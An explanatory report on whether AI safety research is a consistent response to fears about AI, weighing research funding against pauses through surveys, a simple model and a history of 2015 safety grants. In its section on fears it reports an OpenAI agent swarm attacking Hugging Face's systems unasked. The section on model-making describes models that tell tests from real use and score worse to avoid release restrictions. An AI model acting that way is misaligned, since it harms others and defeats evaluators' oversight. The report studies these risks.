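# Fund AI research or halt it: whether safety research is a consistent response to fears about AI, and the case for a moratorium

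## The fears, the research and the calls to stop

Since the mid-2010s, many of the people who warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe have also funded AI research or built AI themselves. Elon Musk has done all three. In January 2015 he signed an open letter calling for research on how to make AI safe, and that December he helped found OpenAI, the laboratory that later released ChatGPT. In March 2023 he signed a second letter, calling on laboratories to pause training more powerful models for at least six months. By July he had announced his own AI company, xAI. In September 2026 he warned again, alongside the heads of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, that AI could escape human control, according to BNN Bloomberg's *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026).

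Critics call safety research an inconsistent response to fears about AI, arguing that anyone who thinks a technology might kill everybody should ask for it to stop. Defenders reply that research makes the technology less dangerous, and some add that it is better for careful people to build it than careless ones. A third group, which includes some former defenders, wants developers to halt, temporarily or permanently.

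### What people fear

The central fear in the dispute is loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain it only at extreme cost, or not at all. According to the report, systems would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that allowed them to do so. Developers could create this tendency unintentionally, because they train a model's behaviour instead of programming it directly, and training can teach the wrong lesson. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Alignment, a part of safety research, tries to prevent such failures by making AI systems pursue what their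 developers and users intend. A larger failure came in the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (programs that plan and act with little supervision) attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, judged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a more capable swarm with similar faults could have done catastrophic damage.

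A person with bad intentions could use a capable AI to cause a catastrophe even if the AI does exactly what it is told. The usual examples are cyberattacks and biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in cyberattacks. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

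Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a stronger successor. The worry is that this would produce superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, before anyone knew how to control it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that no system could yet develop its own successor unaided, but that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. The evaluation group METR later estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen in one year by as much as they would previously have risen in two, and it attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. Salvaggio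 (2026), who regards the idea of recursive self-improvement as speculative, points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic commissioned this estimate and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful. Outsiders therefore cannot check the figure, though it does seem to show some acceleration.

### Who shares the fears, and who does not

Many of the people who build AI are now worried about it too. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI might advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%.

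Outside the industry, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts convened by the United Nations, wrote that the gap between what AI can do and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The panel also found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and growing evidence that some had not. In a statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws on AI safety urged AI companies to work together to slow down.

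The doubters have different reasons. Some experts expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, and others expect that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that a superintelligent machine would have no drive to preserve itself unless somebody programmed one in. Even if he is right, people could still misuse AI. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed the employees' statement, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, complained that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Some critics doubt the sincerity of the alarm more than its content, including a former Microsoft executive who wrote that the companies "could just stop".

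AI at the end of 2026 is already very capable. Amodei (2026) describes it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* as surpassing human abilities "in domain after domain", and an OpenAI employee who signed the July statement wrote of superhuman software engineering and breakthroughs in frontier mathematics. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week.

### Safety research and capabilities research

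AI safety research is meant to make AI systems reliable, controllable and hard to misuse, while capabilities research is meant to make them able to do more. The two are easy to tell apart at the extremes. Designing a faster way to train larger models, for example, is capabilities research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes in safety research estimating the risk of losing control of a system, building secure facilities for testing, and verifying that a system works as its designers specified.

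A good deal of work lies in between and fits both descriptions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people judge a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. This is a way of making a model do what people want, which is the aim of alignment, but it also turns a program that merely continues text into an assistant that customers will pay for. Work on reliability is just as hard to classify, because an agent that invents fewer facts and recovers from its own mistakes is safer but can also take on longer jobs. Even a test for dangerous abilities may show a developer where a model is weak and how to strengthen it.

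Much of the disagreement comes from classifying research differently. Human feedback can count as safety research under the definitions above, which are based on purpose, but critics tend to judge research by its effect and so see it as at least partly capabilities research. Capabilities progress that results from safety work is called spillover. A person can accept that spillover exists and still think the research worthwhile if it reduces the danger by more than the faster progress adds. But spillover means that "fund safety research" and "fund AI research" are not always different requests, which is a large part of why critics distrust the distinction.

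### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of ability reached so far. Developers build these models in stages, and a proposal to halt AI may apply to any stage.

Developers first collect and clean a vast amount of text, images and other data. In pretraining, they feed the data through a neural network, a web of simple processing units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections (the "weights") each time the network makes an error. After billions or trillions of examples, the network has acquired broad knowledge. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers and regulators measure this effort as compute, the processing power used to train or run AI, counted in operations (FLOP) or in chips. Few organisations can assemble that much compute, and a site with so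 many chips is hard to hide, so pretraining is an obvious place to apply a halt. The 2023 letter was aimed at the training of new, larger models. In November 2026 Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

The developer then trains the model further, in a stage known as post-training. This stage uses human feedback and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for solving problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and programming. Post-training shapes how a model behaves, but it also makes the model more capable. Bengio and colleagues found that by 2025 improvements came increasingly from this stage and from giving finished models more compute while they work on an answer. A halt that covered only pretraining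 would leave both routes open, along with distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Distillation cannot push the frontier forward, because it needs a stronger model to copy, but it helps others catch up, and some researchers have done it with as few as 1,000 examples.

Developers usually alternate post-training with testing, checking whether a model does its job and whether it has dangerous abilities, for instance in hacking or biology. Some proposals would make further training or release depend on the results. Such rules would be only as reliable as the tests, and models can increasingly tell a test from real use. In some experiments, models scored worse than usual after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions on their release.

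Release is the last stage. The developer combines the model with other software, such as a chat window, web access and filters against harmful requests, and puts the system to use. The first users may be the company's own staff. This matters for recursive self-improvement, because a company can use a new model for AI research without ever selling it, and a ban on public release would not prevent that. Release can also mean publishing the weights for anyone to download. Developers cannot recall published weights, and other people can remove the safeguards more easily, so a later halt would be too late for that model.

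### The responses under dispute

Five responses compete, and people often run them together.

One response to fears about AI is to fund safety research without restricting the rest of AI development. Governments, charities and companies can all do this.

Another response is to build the technology oneself, carefully. Amodei calls this a "middle way" between leaving AI to others and building it recklessly, and hopes that a safety-minded company at the front of the field will lead its competitors to take similar care. Some companies add a stopping rule, an advance commitment to halt training or release if stated conditions are met.

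A developer or government can also pace AI, which means slowing the rate at which frontier models improve without halting development, so that safety work has time to keep up. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* asked only that the US government help develop the means of pacing, in case the world needed them.

A pause, or moratorium, halts a defined kind of AI development, either for a fixed time or until a stated condition is met. News reports confuse this with pacing. Reuters described the company heads' warnings of September 2026 as a call for a pause, but Amodei wrote in his essay that month that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

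Prohibition is a legal ban on a kind of AI, with no fixed end date. The people who called for a ban on superintelligence in 2025 said it could be lifted once there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that the work would be safe. That brings their proposal close to a conditional pause. The practical difference is how long the signatories were prepared to wait, since the conditions might never be met.

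A person can hold several of these positions at once. Amodei supports safety research, building carefully and pacing, but rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Someone who wants a prohibition on superintelligence can also want more money for safety research in the meantime and have no objection to AI that reads X-rays. We therefore learn very little from hearing that someone "supports AI research" or "wants to stop AI" unless we know which research, which stage of development and which kind of AI they have in mind.

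### Timeline

- **January 2015:** Stephen Hawking, Musk and dozens of AI experts sign the open letter asking for research on safe and beneficial AI.
- **December 2015:** Musk, Sam Altman and others found OpenAI.
- **March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, publishes the letter calling for a six-month pause.
- **October 2025:** Hundreds of public figures call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.
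- **July 2026:** Employees of the leading AI companies publish *Pacing the Frontier*.
- **September 2026:** Amodei calls for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman and Musk join in the warnings.
- **November 2026:** Amodei proposes legislation to pace AI and announces that Anthropic has delayed its next model.

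## The charge of inconsistency and the conditions under which it holds

The plainest statement of the charge of inconsistency is a comparison the blogger Scott Alexander made in 2022. Environmentalists and oil companies mostly keep their distance from each other, but AI safety researchers were friendly with the people building AI, and the two groups formed something like a single community. Alexander thought this was sensible, and Grace summarised his reasons in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). He argued that a campaign against AI companies would slow the careful ones and give the reckless ones the lead, that worldwide agreement looked very hard to reach, and that the companies' goodwill was useful to safety work.

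Safety advocates once said that they did not want AI to slow down. In December 2015 Robert Atkinson, the president of an American technology think tank, called them Luddites, after the English workers who smashed textile machines in the 1810s. Russell and Tegmark (2015) replied in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, on the website of the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark heads. They wrote that their goal was "not to slow down AI research, but to ensure its continuation". They cited the billion dollars behind the new OpenAI as proof that warnings about AI had not hurt its funding, and they warned that without safety research, accidents might reduce public confidence and slow the field. Just over seven years later, the same institute published the letter calling for a pause.

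The institute changed its position, but both positions can be consistent with the same fear. In 2015 Russell and Tegmark thought safety research was worth doing even if nobody needed the results for many decades, and a six-month pause would make no difference to a danger that distant. They also supported a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, so they had no objection in principle to prohibiting a kind of AI. The charge is stronger against anyone who came to believe that the danger was close and still asked only for research.

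Critics tend to conflate three accusations against people worried about AI: that they contradict themselves, that their actions do not work, and that they do not mean what they say. Proving a contradiction requires showing that a person's beliefs rule out their actions. Proving ineffectiveness requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, and proving insincerity requires evidence of what the person privately believes. Evidence for one accusation is often weak evidence for the others.

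### Contradiction between belief and action

Grace, who studies expert opinion on AI, complained in 2022 that people worried about extinction had mostly dismissed the idea of not building the dangerous machine. She said they were enthusiastic about designing a safe superintelligence, although it was extremely hard, but treated persuading people to slow down as hopeless because it was hard. She argued that societies routinely hold back valuable technologies. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide, and hardly anyone anywhere pursues human cloning. Grace had no strong view on whether slowing AI was right, though her first guess was "probably". She wanted people to think about it before ruling it out.

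This kind of double standard is a fault in reasoning, but not a contradiction. A contradiction would require someone to believe that the danger is serious and that a halt would reduce it without unacceptable drawbacks, yet oppose the halt. The first belief is easy to document. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation, and quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". But people who build AI usually deny that a halt would help, arguing that somebody less careful would carry on.

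Grace examined this reply with a simple game. Two players each decide whether to build a powerful AI. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. But if anyone builds, there is some chance, say 50%, that the AI destroys everything, in which case both players lose 10. Each player then does best by matching the other's choice. If the rival abstains, abstaining yields 0, while building loses 1 on average. If the rival builds, building loses 6 on average, while abstaining loses 10.

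With these payoffs, building is the better choice whatever the rival does if the chance of destruction is below 45%, and the worse choice whatever the rival does if it is above 90%. Grace stresses that the numbers are invented, and a loss of 10 is far too low for human extinction. If we raise it to 100, the lower threshold falls from 45% to about 8%, so a player who puts the risk at 25% should abstain if the rival will. The upper threshold stays at 90%, because a player who abstains while the rival builds faces the same chance of destruction. Someone who fears AI and builds it can therefore be consistent, but this depends almost entirely on believing that others will not stop. In the game, a second builder also adds no danger, but joining in is harder to justify if racing makes both players careless.

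A more detailed model by Grace favours safety research. In one version, the rival puts everything into capabilities, and unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom. The player still does best to spend everything on safety rather than racing, because half the benefit of safety work carries over to the rival, who is likely to finish first.

The comparison with environmentalists may also misrepresent what safety researchers want. AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a reply to Alexander, compares them to the minority of environmentalists who accept that the world will go on burning oil and campaign for pipelines that leak less. On this account, safety and capabilities researchers both want a technological utopia and both think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, is the best way to build it. They disagree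 mainly about how hard alignment will be. If that is right, a safety researcher who takes a job at an AI company has not betrayed a cause. The reply calls for more people who, like advocates of wind and nuclear power, would pursue an alternative, working directly on cures and cheap energy and refusing to accept that AGI is inevitable.

### What AI researchers want

The charge of contradiction also assumes that worried people oppose slowing down, but surveys of AI researchers give this only limited support. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of respondents to the newest survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

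Support was lower in 2023, when *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers. Respondents chose the speed of progress over the next five years that would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. This assumption removed the worry about losing a race, but still only about 35% chose slower progress, while 27% chose the current speed and 38% chose faster progress. The two surveys used different questions, so the difference between their results does not measure a change of opinion.

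In the 2023 survey, 70% of respondents also wanted society to prioritize safety research more. If similar people answered both questions, at least a third of the field wanted more safety research without slower progress, the combination critics call inconsistent. But most of these people were probably not very frightened. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 5%, and 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. A person can reasonably want more research on a 5% risk without wanting to halt a technology that will probably do good, though others would think a 5% risk far too high to accept.

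To test the charge, we need to know what the most worried people want. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 experts when humanity should build AGI. The safety researchers mostly answered "eventually, but not soon". Experts who saw AI as a controllable tool wanted it sooner, and tended to think we could always turn off an AI that misbehaved. So in this sample the more worried experts wanted to wait longer, contrary to what the critics suppose. However, only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, and most of those had attended the same fellowship in Cambridge.

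O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, found a pattern that better fits the critics' charge. In mid-2024 they surveyed 4,260 researchers, of whom 51% thought AGI inevitable. This group was more likely than the other respondents to name alignment or existential risk as their greatest worry (5% against 1%), but also much more likely to say that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. These may be different people within the group, since 95% of it named some other worry. Still, believing that AGI is inevitable could explain both attitudes, because it makes the danger seem real and restraint seem pointless.

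Researchers who share a fear can disagree about the remedy. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in the summer of 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but they disagreed about timing and how to govern it, and some explained why a particular remedy might be worse than the problem.

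All these surveys have weaknesses. Fewer than one in ten of the researchers invited by O'Donovan and colleagues completed the questionnaire, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported criticism that the 2023 survey was biased toward alarm. Still, the results show that not everyone who fears AI opposes slowing it. The charge of inconsistency is better directed at named people and organisations than at a whole field.

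### Ineffective action

In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025), Ben Landau-Taylor, a writer on industrial economics, accuses the people he calls "AI Doomers" of bringing about what they fear. He argues that they inspired ambitious people to build superintelligence by telling the world it was possible and immensely powerful. They also supplied money and staff. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder concerned about AI risk, directed $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit. From 2015 AI companies recruited at the conferences of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources.

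The philosopher Émile P. Torres tells much the same history in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024). Jaan Tallinn, a Skype founder who calls AI by far the biggest risk of the century, helped found the Future of Life Institute and signed its call for a pause. He also invested early in DeepMind and later put $25 million into Anthropic. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of shutting AI down, helped found the annual conference through which DeepMind's founders met their first major backer. Altman has written, partly in jest, that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI".

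These connections are real, and Landau-Taylor says he and others predicted the result. In 2013 he asked leaders of the movement whether their warnings might inspire people to speed AI up, and they agreed it was plausible. But to show that the warnings did harm, we would have to know how AI would have developed without them. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed thought AI progress over the previous decade had depended most on the falling cost of computing, though funding had also mattered. People worried about extinction did nothing to lower that cost. They probably did cause some laboratories to be founded earlier, but nobody has shown whether this made dangerous AI arrive sooner, or by how much.

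The history is also mainly about founding, staffing and investing in AI companies, so it is much less relevant to funding safety research at a university, except where that research also makes AI more capable.

Landau-Taylor is equally critical of the people who want a pause. He argues that a delay is useful only if society will handle AI better later, and that American institutions have been getting worse for decades. He also expects that a government convinced of AI's importance would develop it for military purposes instead of restricting it. This is a useful objection to anyone who assumes that society automatically becomes wiser with time. However, many supporters of a pause want the time for technical work on alignment, and technical knowledge tends to accumulate even when governments decline. Landau-Taylor says very little about whether such work could succeed during a pause, although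 the case for a pause largely depends on it.

### Insincerity

The suspicion of bad faith grew in 2023. That May, hundreds of researchers signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind also signed, as *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) recounts. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes the reaction. Meredith Whittaker, head of the messaging service Signal, was among those who noted that some prominent signatories of that year's letters ran AI companies and could have paused on their own. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson called the May statement "openly regulatory interference".

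Neither complaint settles the matter. The statement that the three company heads signed did not ask for a pause, so they broke no promise in it by continuing to build. An executive might also sincerely expect that if one company stopped alone, a competitor would take over the work. But alarm can serve a company's interests, because it makes the product seem powerful and may lead to rules that only large firms can afford to follow. Since a sincere executive and a cynical one could behave identically, self-interest is a reason for suspicion but not proof of insincerity.

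Better evidence would be a private statement that contradicts a public one, or a sacrifice that only a believer would make. Some of the alarm certainly predates the fortunes. Altman called superhuman AI a threat to humanity's existence in 2015, before OpenAI had a product. Anthropic also gave up something, though not much, by delaying its next model.

Musk, who signed the pause letter and then started xAI, is harder to defend, but signing is weak evidence of what a person wanted. *Why They're Worried* (2023) reports interviews with other signatories, many of whom said that a six-month pause was neither realistic nor the best solution. They had signed to urge caution on developers, regulators and the public. Musk may have had similar motives, or he may have hoped that competitors would wait while he caught up, and his public actions fit both explanations.

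### When research helps and when a pause helps

Whether someone worried about AI should fund research, support a pause or do both depends on a few quantities. The model below, devised for this report, illustrates this with invented numbers.

Suppose that safety methods good enough for dangerous AI will be ready in S years, and that dangerous AI will arrive in C years. If S is larger than C, humanity spends S − C years with an AI that it cannot make safe, and we can use the length of this gap as a rough measure of the danger. Funding safety research brings the safety methods forward by a years. Because of spillover, it also brings dangerous AI forward by b years. The new gap is

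(S − a) − (C − b) = (S − C) − (a − b),

so funding helps only if a is greater than b.

A pause lasts d years, during which safety work continues at a fraction r of its normal rate. The fraction may be below 1 because safety researchers learn from studying new models. The pause therefore postpones the safety methods by (1 − r)d years. It postpones dangerous AI by e years, which may be less than d if some developers ignore the pause or if unused chips and ideas let them catch up quickly afterwards. The new gap is

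(S − C) + (1 − r)d − e,

so a pause helps only if e is greater than (1 − r)d.

Let S be 12 and C be 8, so the gap is 4 years. For funding, let a = 2 and b = 0.5. For the pause, let d = 3 and r = 0.8, with e = 3 if the pause holds and e = 0.5 if it mostly fails.

| Response | Safety methods ready (years) | Dangerous AI arrives (years) | Gap (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Funding only | 10 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
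| Pause that holds | 12.6 | 11 | 1.6 |
| Pause that mostly fails | 12.6 | 8.5 | 4.1 |
| Funding and a pause that holds | 10.6 | 10.5 | 0.1 |
| Funding and a pause that mostly fails | 10.6 | 8 | 2.6 |

With these numbers, a pause that holds does more good than funding, and the two together almost close the gap. A pause that mostly fails makes matters slightly worse, because it sets safety research back 0.6 years and delays dangerous AI by only 0.5 years. Funding and pausing do not conflict in the model, and would compete only if a campaign for one used up money, staff or goodwill that the other needs.

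The model also shows what a person must believe to oppose a pause consistently. A pause that holds completely delays dangerous AI by the pause's full length (e = d), so it narrows the gap unless safety work stops altogether. If safety work continues at 80% of its normal rate, even a leaky pause helps, provided that it delays dangerous AI by more than a fifth of its own length. Someone who expects a gap and rejects a pause on safety grounds must therefore think that the pause would leak very badly or that safety work would almost stop. Similarly, someone who funds research to reduce the danger must think that it speeds up safety more than it speeds up dangerous AI. A person who holds none of these beliefs but still funds research and opposes a pause is open to the charge of contradiction, unless they oppose the pause because of its cost.

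The model leaves out several things, including the harm a pause would do by postponing any medicines and other benefits of better AI. Some people would die before those benefits arrived. The model also treats S and C as known dates, although experts disagree about them by decades. It doesn't account for deliberate misuse, who builds the first dangerous AI, or whether that developer would use the available safety methods. And it measures the danger only by the length of the gap, although a well-prepared society might fare better during four years with an unsafe AI than an unprepared one would during two.

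### People who reject the choice

Most AI researchers do not share the fear behind the dispute. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked respondents for their single biggest worry about AI, only about 3% named existential risk. More named malicious use, misinformation or job losses. This does not show that the other 97% think extinction impossible, and the survey took place more than two years before the end of 2026. But 87% thought that AI's benefits would outweigh or balance its risks, and people with that view have no obvious reason to choose between a crash programme of alignment research and a halt. According to *Measuring the Machine*, many critics of the 2023 letters objected instead that the letters neglected harms AI was already doing.

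Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out a fuller alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expected AI to transform society as electricity and the internet had, and objected to treating it as a separate species that might become superintelligent. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* in November 2026, after another year and a half of rapid progress. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to test for it. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written from open-ended research. Kapoor and his colleagues think AI is far worse at this kind of work than at problems with checkable answers.

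Kapoor and colleagues argue that AI executives and many of the industry's fiercest critics make the same mistake. Both assume that the abilities of AI systems will decide what happens to society, so both concentrate on raising or limiting those abilities. Kapoor and colleagues think the speed at which people and organisations change matters more. They grant that slowing AI down "can buy valuable time", but they expect very capable models to be widely available regardless, so they want a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected of these defences.

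In the model, resilience makes each year of the gap less dangerous but does not shorten the gap. That is valuable if the danger comes from cyberattacks or engineered diseases, because people can repair software and stockpile vaccines, and it remains useful if alignment research and a pause both fall short. It is less reassuring to people who fear permanently losing control of a superintelligence, since recovery may then be impossible. They can support resilience too, but they still have to decide what to do about S and C.

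## How funding safety research is meant to reduce the risk

People who fund safety research because they fear AI reason roughly as follows. The danger of a powerful AI system depends on what its builders know when they switch it on, including whether they can tell what it is trying to do and correct it if they got something wrong. Researchers can gain that knowledge in advance if somebody pays them. Companies spend far more on making AI more capable than anyone spends on this work, so extra money should do a lot of good. In the model above, they are claiming that a, the number of years by which funding brings safety methods forward, is large and cheap to increase. But a must still exceed b, the loss from spillover.

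Malay Mail (2015) reported that Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute described a race between the growing power of AI and the growing wisdom with which people managed it. He complained that all the investment until then had gone into making the systems more intelligent. Russell and Tegmark thought safety research should start early because the hardest questions might take decades to answer.

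*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) argues that funders need not be sure of the danger. It compares a modest research budget to home insurance, which people buy although their house will probably not burn down. It also notes that Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the greatest nuclear physicist of his time, dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. But insurance pays out when the house burns, whereas safety research may produce nothing useful by the time people need it, so the argument for funding it depends on how likely the research is to succeed.

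### Differential development

The idea behind this strategy, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named "differential technological development", is older than the 2015 letter. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) argued that a technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to prevent, because no ban can be fully enforced in a world of many independent powers. A few violations of a ban on ozone-destroying chemicals may do limited harm, but a single violation of a ban on a self-replicating weapon could be fatal. Bostrom thought people had more influence over the order in which technologies arrive, and that they should try to slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. In biotechnology, for example, they should promote vaccines, sensors and protective gear while delaying biological weapons.

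Bostrom put superintelligence among the technologies to speed up. He acknowledged its dangers but thought that humanity would have to face them eventually, and that an early superintelligence could help with other risks, such as those from nanotechnology. So the same principle can support speeding up AI or slowing it down, depending on which dangers a person considers greatest and which they consider unavoidable.

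Later versions of the principle still covered both advancing some technologies and delaying others. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as quoted in *Differential technological development*, Bostrom wrote that "turning funding spigots on or off" could affect when a technology appears and who develops it. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) proposed that governments and other funders consider related technologies as a group and ask which to advance and which to "delay or halt". The technologies they considered worth advancing make a risky technology safer, defend against it or replace it, as low-emission energy replaces coal. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, promotes a related philosophy called d/acc, in which the d stands for "defensive" among other things. According to Coinlive, he later added legal liability for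 AI developers and users, and a mechanism for a worldwide "soft pause" on industrial computing hardware.

Differential development has included slowing the dangerous technology from the start, so it is a poor reason to prefer research to a pause. People who fund alignment and do nothing to slow capabilities follow only half of the principle. They may have a good reason, such as Bostrom's doubts about bans, but they need to argue for it separately. The principle is also harder to apply to AI than to biology, because a vaccine is separate from a biological weapon, while an alignment method is usually part of the same system whose abilities people fear.

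### The 2015 letter and its research agenda

The Future of Life Institute turned the idea into a research programme in January 2015, just after holding a three-day conference in Puerto Rico where 79 people discussed the future of AI. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) summarised the resulting letter as an argument that rapid progress made it timely to research how to make AI "robust and beneficial" as well as more capable. More than 8,600 people had signed by the end of the year. The letter contained no call to halt research, which probably helps explain why research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed it along with the founders of DeepMind.

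Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wrote the research agenda that accompanied the letter. They divided the technical work into four problems.

**Verification** means proving that a system satisfies a formal specification. Engineers have done this for seL4, the core of an operating system, by checking mathematically that it would not crash or perform certain unsafe operations. Doing the same for AI is harder because the designers know only part of the environment in which the system will operate, and because a system that learns can change its behaviour. A system that rewrites itself is harder still to verify because, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a formal system powerful enough to reason about its successor cannot straightforwardly prove that an equally powerful successor is sound.

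**Validity** means ensuring that a system that meets its specification does not do things its users do not want. The agenda's example is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. The designer should have asked for a clean floor. A proof that the robot meets its specification would not catch this mistake, because the robot does meet it. Much of what researchers now call alignment falls under validity.

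**Security** means preventing outsiders from manipulating a system, and **control** means letting people correct it once it is running. The paper summarises control as "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" Its near-term examples are mainly vehicles and weapons, such as a self-driving car that must hand the wheel back to a person in time.

The agenda also included unemployment, inequality, privacy, legal liability for self-driving cars and the ethics of autonomous weapons. This breadth made the letter easy to sign, but it also allowed researchers to follow the agenda without working on the catastrophe that worried people like Musk.

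### What Musk's 10 million dollars bought

Musk gave the institute $10 million a few days after the letter appeared, saying he agreed with the AI researchers who had signed it. CSER (2015), a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, announced that most of the money would go to technical research and the rest to fields such as economics, law and ethics. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded.

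About 300 applicants asked the Future of Life Institute for a total of about $105 million, and it chose 37 of them. The institute has given the total awarded as both $7.1 million and $6.5 million, while the grants listed in its *2015 Annual Report* (2016) add up to $6.7 million. The rough totals below group those grants by their titles and published summaries. A few grants would fit in more than one row.

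| Kind of work | Grants | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Aligning or controlling advanced AI | 9 | $1.27 million |
| Reliability, verification, security and explanation | 10 | $1.66 million |
| Machine ethics and the design of groups of AI agents | 4 | $0.88 million |
| Policy, economics, forecasting and strategy | 10 | $2.45 million |
| Conferences and education | 4 | $0.45 million |

The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a centre at Oxford and Cambridge to study AI policy and strategy. Stuart Russell received $342,727, the largest grant for a single project, to work on giving machines human values. Katja Grace, whose surveys and game are discussed above, received $49,310 for AI Impacts.

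How much of this was safety research depends on the definition. Work on making AI reliable, controllable and hard to misuse accounts for the first two rows, or about 44% of the money, and adding machine ethics raises the share to 57%. Only the first row, about 19%, deals directly with keeping highly capable AI aligned or under control. It includes a project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, to build simple models of a "corrigible" agent, one that does not resist when its programmers try to correct its goals. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* also describes work that could equally well have improved products. Long Ouyang, for instance, proposed software that would infer what a user meant from a few examples and write the program for them. He was later lead author on OpenAI's paper about training language models to follow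 instructions with human feedback.

Open Philanthropy wrote in *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) that it was too early to be confident about which research directions would matter, and that the main risk was that the research might contribute nothing useful. It found deep learning, the method behind today's frontier models, somewhat under-represented among the winning proposals. It also suspected that pressure to keep budgets small had driven away some strong applicants.

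In its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), Open Philanthropy judged, with low confidence, that four of the funded projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. It might have funded nine others itself. Eight more grants had gone to people in the effective altruism movement who would probably have done similar work anyway. By then the grants had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers. Open Philanthropy had also become more worried about researchers relabeling their existing work as safety research without changing it. A larger safety budget would give researchers more reason to do this.

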